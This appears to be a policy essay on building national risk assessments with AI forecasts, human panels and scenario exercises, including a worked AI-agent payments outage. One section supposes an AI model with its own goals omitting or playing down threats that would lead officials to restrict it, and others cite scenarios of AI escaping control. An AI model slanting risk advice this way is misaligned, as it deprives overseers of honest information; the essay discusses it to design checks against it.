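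AI forecasts are cheap enough to use on questions that nobody would take to a human panel. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely colds in the United States were to halve by 2040. It answered 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, although their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right about 2040. At $8 per forecast, a ministry could get first estimates for 1,000 scenarios for $8,000.

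Alexander then asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, which many people in his movement are working towards. The two systems gave it 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too unlike the ones on which the systems had done well, and admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged him. I think his reason was sound, but officials will be just as tempted to use it when a forecast counts against a policy they like. They could avoid this by deciding, before they see a system's forecasts, which kinds of question they will trust it on.

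### Writing the scenarios

None of these tests requires a model to notice a danger that nobody has mentioned. Lorenz and Fritz say their method is for estimating quantities that someone has already specified. In tournaments, the organisers write the questions.

Fröhling and colleagues tested using AI models to identify risks. Even after repeated runs had almost stopped producing new ideas, specialists could still add to the models' list.

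A government could easily mistake a model that has run out of ideas for a subject with no risks left to find. Suppose it runs one model twice, each run lists 40 scenarios, and 32 appear on both lists. The capture-recapture formula would then estimate a total of

$$\frac{40\times 40}{32}=50$$

scenarios. The two lists together contain 48, so the search would look almost complete. But two runs of one model are nothing like independent searches. A list from a different developer's model would be a better check, and a list from people who hadn't seen either would be better still.

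Personas may not help much. They differed only slightly in Lorenz and Fritz's panels, but those differences were in numbers, and a model told to write as a nurse might still produce stories that a model told to write as a banker would not. An organiser can test this by removing names and places from the stories and having someone match the plots without knowing which persona wrote them. If the stories share most of their plots, the personas have changed only the setting.

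De Neufville once doubted that AI could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind when models began solving important open problems in mathematics. Their success shows that they can find things no person has written down. However, a computer can check a proof, so thousands of agents can attempt a problem and only one has to succeed. Nobody can check most threat scenarios that way, so if a model wrote 10,000 of them, officials would have to read them all.

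Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because an AI agent can test its ideas on a copy of a bank's network, just as people in a prize contest could. Such tests would find technical weaknesses but wouldn't show who might want to exploit them or how customers would react. The model can still help with those questions, for instance by filling in the missing steps of a story that a specialist has sketched.

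### The same texts and the same model

AI models learned from the reports, papers and novels that specialists read, so they may share the specialists' blind spots. This weakens the comparisons with human panels. GPT-5.1 came within five points of a panel on malware, which could mean that both were right or that both relied on the same published opinions. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat such agreement only as supporting evidence and give more weight to questions with known answers. A government could also give the models evidence that isn't in the public literature, such as records of unreported incidents, and check whether their estimates change sensibly.

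Using many models doesn't guarantee many independent views either, for the same reason that ten similar judges are worth only two or three. In the spring tournament, a team of the two best bots beat the best bot alone, but adding more brought no clear improvement, and beyond about ten the team got worse. This was partly because some bots were weak, and probably also because the good ones had so much in common. Among the bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey, all of the top ten used recent OpenAI models. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the best ten's −0.26.

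An obvious remedy is to combine models from several developers, as some bot makers already do. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok because its errors overlap less with those of the other models. The 4.4-point gap between developers' models in the simulated panels also suggests that combining them adds some variety. But models from different developers can still make the same mistake. When estimating ransom payments, two companies' models misread the same sentence, and comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. Lorenz and Fritz noticed it because both panels' estimates for AI-assisted attacks were lower than the figure for attacks without AI.

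### Asking the suspect

A model asked about threats from AI may be one of the systems that officials should worry about. If it had goals of its own, it could leave out the scenario that would lead officials to restrict it, or call that scenario unlikely. It could also omit or play down threats without having such goals, because developers train models to avoid giving details about weapons and have a commercial interest in how dangerous their products appear.

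The comparisons so far don't show models consistently playing down the danger. The simulated experts of 2025 estimated a lower total risk than people did, but Opus 4.1 later estimated higher risks than either human panel in the malware study. But all of those questions were about criminals using AI. A model has a more direct conflict of interest when the question is whether AI agents might escape their developers' control.

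One possible check is to ask the model each question twice, once about an AI agent and once about a human contractor with the same skills and access. The answers may differ for good reason, since a contractor can't copy himself, but the model should be able to explain the difference. Simulated panels are easy enough to rerun that this could be done for every scenario. A model that recognised the test could still slant both answers, so the check would detect unintended bias more easily than deliberate bias.

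The open-weight models performed well, so governments can use them as another safeguard. A government can run one on its own computers, so the developer never learns which weaknesses officials are asking about. Officials can also keep the version fixed and compare its answers with those of newer models. An older model is less likely to be capable of subtle deception, though it may also know less about what newer systems can do.

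Human reviewers are necessary in any case. An expert can spot a simulated estimate that looks wrong, but a missing scenario is much harder to notice, especially after reading dozens of others. Some reviewers should therefore write their own lists of scenarios before they see the model's, while others start from the model's list and look for gaps, as Fröhling's specialists did.

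## How should a government combine these methods?

Britain keeps a list of disasters to prepare for and publicly explains how officials compile it. The full list, the National Security Risk Assessment, is secret. The public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. Its method already includes some of what a combined process would need.

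### How Britain picks its worst cases

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department, which writes the scenario and scores it with help from experts. The scenario is a "reasonable worst case", which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For an attack, the owner weighs the attackers' intent and ability and the target's weaknesses. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), likelihood scores run from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), and the top impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds.

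Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the results. The government hopes that this prevents groupthink, but the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes a narrow role for the reviewers, who refine what the department submitted, point out uncertainty and help to settle inconsistent impact scores. Someone who starts from a department's scenario is more likely to correct it than to notice one that nobody submitted. Officials already consult outsiders when they first draw up the list, and could easily ask them to write their own lists separately. The word "plausible" may also limit what people imagine, since it hardly widened their estimates in Derbyshire's experiment.

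Many changes in the 2026 edition followed real events. Officials revised the power-cut scenario after the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, added a cyberattack on water systems after reports of such attacks, and added "digital resilience failure" after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Learning from events is sensible, but it can lead a government to treat the worst event on record as the worst possible.

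Covid-19 exposed a related fault in the register. Until 2023 its pandemic scenario was a disease like influenza, because officials assumed that a plan for influenza would mostly suit other respiratory diseases. They now use several varied scenarios to assess a risk's impact.

#### Where AI fits

The register treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, which officials assess by a separate method. A slow trend has no single worst-case event to rehearse. Risk owners must still show how AI could worsen the sudden events on the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

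In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include AI escaping human control. He replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the technology department's separate AI Risk Register includes such scenarios. He didn't describe them or say how likely they are. Loss of control isn't among the most significant risks in the July guide.

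The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios. In one, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly every intellectual task, misaligned systems pose severe risks and developers neglect safety as they race each other. An official quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* hoped the five would become a "shared baseline" for all departments. This would make their plans easier to compare, but every department would then miss whatever the five scenarios leave out.

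### Other governments

The United States has ordered something similar. In the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order from March, the president gave officials 240 days to produce a National Risk Register. It isn't clear whether they finished it. Under the same order, officials must move away from an "all-hazards" approach, which Britain still uses. A second order, from June 2026, is more about defences than scenarios. According to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it is meant to give local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks access to AI tools for cybersecurity.

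The European Union is working on several lists and plans at once. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a study of 47 risks, including unlikely events with large effects. The European Commission planned a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats for 2026, and in July it published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. Incident reports cover only what has already happened, but they could supply indicators that several countries count in the same way.

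### Two proposals for joining the steps

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay by J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to connect scenarios to probabilities. A team writes several very different scenarios and lists the early signs that would suggest the world is heading towards each one. The team then turns those signs into clusters of short-run questions for forecasters. The forecasters' answers, and later the outcomes, show officials which scenario is becoming more likely.

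Asking a superforecaster panel short-run questions related to a scenario makes better use of it than asking directly about a catastrophe in 2050. The weak point is the link between those questions and the scenario, as Tetlock's own 2022 warning about such questions implies. The plan should work best for scenarios a few years ahead, in which the early steps lead fairly directly to the harm.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, started from the government's response instead. They wrote three scenarios for the US government: an AI system escapes control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and users get round a public model's safeguards to build biological weapons. For each, they asked how officials would detect the threat, what they could do about it and what was missing. In the first scenario, some worried employees at the AI company might have warned the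 government but didn't know whom to contact. The paper therefore recommends a hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. It also recommends a dedicated emergency unit, response plans with "triggers" fixed in advance, and regular drills.

The paper claims only that its scenarios are plausible. That is enough to justify a hotline, which is cheap, but a government deciding whether to spend billions would want to know how likely the scenarios are. Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters could supply both the odds and the triggers.

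### A model that eleven people checked

One published study has combined several of these methods. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) used a model to estimate how likely a lone attacker or a very small group is to start an epidemic. Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the model.

Righetti divided the people who might try into three groups and estimated four quantities for each. The arrows show how the estimates change if AI becomes a good coach for both laboratory work and planning an attack:

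| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | People with a science, technology, engineering or maths degree | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The model multiplies the four figures in each column, adds the columns and multiplies the total by 20%, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The report labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but its results follow only if that row is the share who succeed. The rounded figures give about 0.16% a year without the AI coach and 1.1% with it, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from Righetti's simulations.

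Breaking the risk down this way shows where it comes from. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without the coach, while people with science and engineering degrees account for about 60% with it. The calculation also makes explicit the assumption that better tools will tempt more people to try, which no laboratory test can check. Without the doubled rates in the last row, the risk with AI would be about 0.7%.

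The reviewers spent about five hours each and received $1,000 if they were experts or $400 if they were superforecasters. They estimated the quantities, saw what their figures implied, and could then give a different overall answer if they didn't trust the model. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's responses and could revise their own.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | Righetti | Reviewers' median |
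|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| With the AI coach | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

Both medians are within a factor of two of Righetti's, a small gap compared with the ranges in brackets. But the reviewers disagreed more than the medians suggest, and some of their ranges for the same quantity didn't overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own. Righetti acknowledges that this made them better informed but risked anchoring them. A government could get both unanchored and informed estimates by collecting a first set before anyone sees the draft.

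The remaining disagreement might not matter to an official, because both estimates fall in the register's 1–5% band. Britain assesses the risk of attacks over two years, and over that period the risk with the AI coach is about 2.1% by Righetti's estimate and 1.2% by the reviewers'.

The study also has an unusually clear indicator. The laboratory part of the coach would count as existing once a controlled trial found that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make an influenza virus. In the trial with 153 novices, models from the summer of 2025 produced no such rise.

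### One scenario from start to finish

Righetti's study begins with a threat biosecurity experts already knew. The following example applies the whole process to a less familiar threat. Everything in it is invented except where a source is named.

It concerns payments, where the Bank of England already expects change. In the speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described companies working to let AI agents complete purchases by themselves. She also told central banks to expect more disruption that hits several firms at once. In March the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). The finance industry has also published two AI scenarios for firms to test themselves against, Breeden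 told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Both scenarios are about attackers, so adding one about an accident would be useful.

#### Generating and merging

The government asks five groups the same question: "How could AI, within the next two years, stop people from paying for things for more than a day?" The groups are payment engineers, a red cell, two novelists working with shopkeepers and bank-branch staff, a superforecaster panel competing for prizes, and AI models from two developers. Everyone writes alone first, and nobody sees another group's list.

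An engineer suggests that an update makes shopping agents misread a "payment received" message as a failure, so they keep trying to pay. A shopkeeper describes a Friday when cards stop working and the shop has too little change to take cash. A red cell member imagines a criminal who sends the misleading message on purpose. One of the AI models produces a scenario in which agents at several banks move money at the same moment because they all read the same false report.

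An editor who doesn't know who wrote what now merges the lists, counting two scenarios as one if the same safeguard would stop both. The engineer's and the criminal's stories are variants of one scenario, because a limit on repeated payments would stop either. The false report needs a different safeguard, so it stays separate. The shopkeeper's story includes no cause but describes the consequences better than anyone else's, so the editor attaches it to the engineer's.

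Britain's finance industry already combines lists of risks with other sources. UK Finance, its trade body, describes a list of systemic risks that draws on the views of senior executives, an industry system for monitoring threats, a library of scenarios and the National Risk Register. The people behind these sources mostly work in finance or government, so including outsiders such as shopkeepers would be new.

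#### Screening

The engineers look for a step that couldn't happen. They object that the network rejects a second payment with the same reference number, so the repeats would do no harm. The person who wrote the story replies that an agent restarting a purchase would create a new reference number. The engineers test this on a copy of the network, and the repeated payments overload it. The backup site fails too, because it receives the same traffic.

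That last detail matters because the Cabinet Office's existing official scenario for this kind of outage, *Technological failure at a UK critical financial market infrastructure*, relies on a very robust second site for recovery.

#### Indicators

The group then chooses signs to watch and the level of each that would trigger a review:

| Indicator | Where the figure comes from | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
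| Share of payments that AI agents start | Monthly returns from payment firms | 10% |
| Share of those agents that run on one company's model | Monthly returns from payment firms | 50% |
| Bursts of repeated payments by agents at two or more banks on the same day | The network's logs | One such day |

The first two measure how exposed the country is, while the third is a near miss. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority already survey firms' use of AI, and the fourth survey is the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). But a survey every two years is too slow for this purpose.

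#### Probabilities

Half of a new forecasting panel sees the full scenario, and the other half sees only the outcome, a day-long halt to payments caused by AI agents. The organisers also collect forecasts from AI systems and report them separately. After comparing reasons, the panel puts the chance at 2% a year.

The official figures provide a rough check on the panel's estimate. In the 2025 register's matrix, the probability of a technological failure at critical financial infrastructure is above 25% over five years, which is at least 5.6% a year if the risk is constant. A halt caused by AI agents is one kind of technological failure, so its probability has to be lower than the total. If the panel had answered 10%, either its estimate or the government's would probably need to be reviewed.

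Some months later, two banks report bursts of repeated payments on the same day. The panel had judged such a burst four times as likely in a year when the scenario is under way as in other years, at 40% compared with 10%. Imagine 1,000 such years. The scenario is under way in 20 of them, and 8 of those have a burst. Of the other 980, 98 have one. The new probability is therefore

$$\frac{8}{8+98}\approx 7.5\%$$

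The risk has almost quadrupled, yet 98 of the 106 warnings would be false alarms. The first response should therefore be a small step that officials won't regret, such as a temporary limit on how often an agent can retry. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability to about 25% and justify a stronger response. Another bank reporting the same fault would add very little.

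The ratio of four is also a judgement. If the true ratio were two, the probability would rise only to 3.9%, and if it were ten, to about 17%. Officials should see those figures alongside the 7.5%.

#### Rehearsing, and making someone answer

Several teams then act out the scenario, with people playing the banks, the company behind the AI model, the network, the Treasury and a supermarket chain. Most teams find that nobody can stop payments by agents without also stopping payments by people.

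Exercises of this kind have changed British policy before. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 test in which corrupted data disrupted a retail payment system. Firms learned that they should plan ways to soften the effects, such as giving customers credit, as well as look for another way to make the payments. As a result, the Financial Policy Committee revised its limit on tolerable disruption.

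Finally, one named official receives the scenario, the indicators and the results of the exercise, and has 30 days to act or explain in writing why not. When an indicator reaches its trigger, the deadline is two days. The official needs the legal power to order the first response, because otherwise those two days would be spent finding someone who has it.

### Cost and speed

Most of these methods are cheap. Righetti's eleven reviewers cost $8,000 in fees, and AI forecasts cost far less. A standing team of writers like France's is much more expensive, and large exercises take up many senior people's time. A government could therefore collect hundreds of scenarios, get quick AI estimates for all of them, send perhaps 30 to a human panel and rehearse three or four. It should use the AI estimates only to decide the order in which people look at the scenarios, since a model might underrate the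 ones people need to see.

Even the expensive stages can pay for themselves. If a payment halt would cost £10 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £200 million a year. A process that costs £2 million a year breaks even if it reduces that loss by 1%.

The harder problem is that AI can advance a lot before a test's findings are published. Breeden's speech cited estimates that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. The Bank launched its 2026 test, about the failure of a cloud provider, in April and will publish the findings in summer 2027. At the 2024 pace, the length of task would grow about 13-fold in those 15 or so months. The 2027 test will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), so any published findings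 about them are probably at least a year away.

The slow tests are still worth running, because the way banks depend on one another changes much more slowly than AI does. But I would review the scenarios and probabilities every three months, and immediately when an indicator reaches its trigger or a new model does something the panel had thought unlikely. Britain has moved in this direction by updating its risk assessments continuously instead of in occasional large editions.

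### Should a low probability remove a severe scenario?

A government can't prepare for everything, and important warnings are easy to miss in a list of risks that is too long. Britain keeps its list usable by excluding "highly unlikely" extreme scenarios. But nobody has shown that panels can tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.5% risk, so a strict cut-off in that range would remove some scenarios more or less at random.

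The impact scale makes the problem worse because its top score has no upper limit. Suppose one scenario has a 4% chance of killing 1,500 people and another has a 0.3% chance of killing 500,000. Both get a 5 for impact, so the first looks worse on the matrix because it is more likely, even though its expected number of deaths is 60 and the second's is 1,500. Adding a sixth and a seventh impact score would fix this.

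Expected deaths can't be the only criterion, though, because anyone can make a scenario look urgent by inventing a large enough disaster and giving it a tiny probability that no one can disprove. Screeners should therefore be able to reject a scenario if one of its steps couldn't happen, whatever the supposed death toll. If a severe scenario survives screening but looks very unlikely, officials could keep it on a reserve list with no budget, but with an indicator to watch and a person responsible for it. For example, the indicator could be a laboratory trial in which AI greatly helps beginners, which would cost almost nothing to watch for.

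### What to publish

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Britain calls its register "transparent by default", though officials leave out some of the most sensitive risks and combine others into groups, showing only their average scores. The EU has become more open too, according to the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026). It released its 2021 threat assessment only as a four-page memo, while the 2026 version has 20 pages and is online. Openness doesn't guarantee attention, however. CSDS says many people in the EU didn't take early assessments of the threat from Russia seriously before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

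An attacker could use a detailed scenario as a plan, but some parts are much riskier to publish than others. In the payment example, the government could safely publish the outcome, the probability, the name of the responsible official and the advice to shops about cash. It should withhold the exact message that confuses the agents until the companies have fixed the fault. It can also publish thresholds for accidents, but it should keep thresholds for attacks secret because an attacker could stay just below them. An independent reviewer with access to the secret parts, including the ideas that officials rejected, could report on whether the process was fair.

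Another worry with AI is that models learn from published text, including stories about AI that deceives people or resists shutdown. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such text in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Models trained on many extra documents about misbehaving AI chose harmful actions more often in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

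The effect is real, but it is a poor reason for a government to keep its scenarios secret. The experiment used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, while a national register would add a few pages to an internet already full of films and novels about rogue machines. Officials could still mark their most detailed scenarios so that developers can exclude them from training. They could also write versions in which the AI system reports the fault and accepts being switched off, which are worth rehearsing anyway.

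### The case for something simpler

Britain prepares mainly for the consequences that many disasters share. If people can't pay for food, shops need cash, card machines that work offline and a way to give credit, whether the cause was an AI agent, a hostile state or a flood. Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which Breeden cites as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions, would help in all three cases. A small country might reasonably skip most of the process above. It could list the services that must not fail, ask two very different groups each year how AI might interrupt those services, hold one drill, and name one official to deal with the results.

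A simpler process is also harder to manipulate. An elaborate one gives its managers many chances to choose the panel, wording or indicator that produces the answer they want, and its numbers can make guesses look scientific.

Planning for consequences works less well when the right response depends on the cause, as it did in RAND's games. A plan for influenza fitted Covid-19 poorly, and a second payment site doesn't help if the same agents flood both. Officials could therefore start with the simple version and ask, for each service on the list, whether knowing the cause would change their response on the first day. Where it would, they need detailed scenarios, indicators that distinguish the causes, and estimates of each cause's likelihood. For the other services, the money would be better spent on generators, cash and spare equipment.
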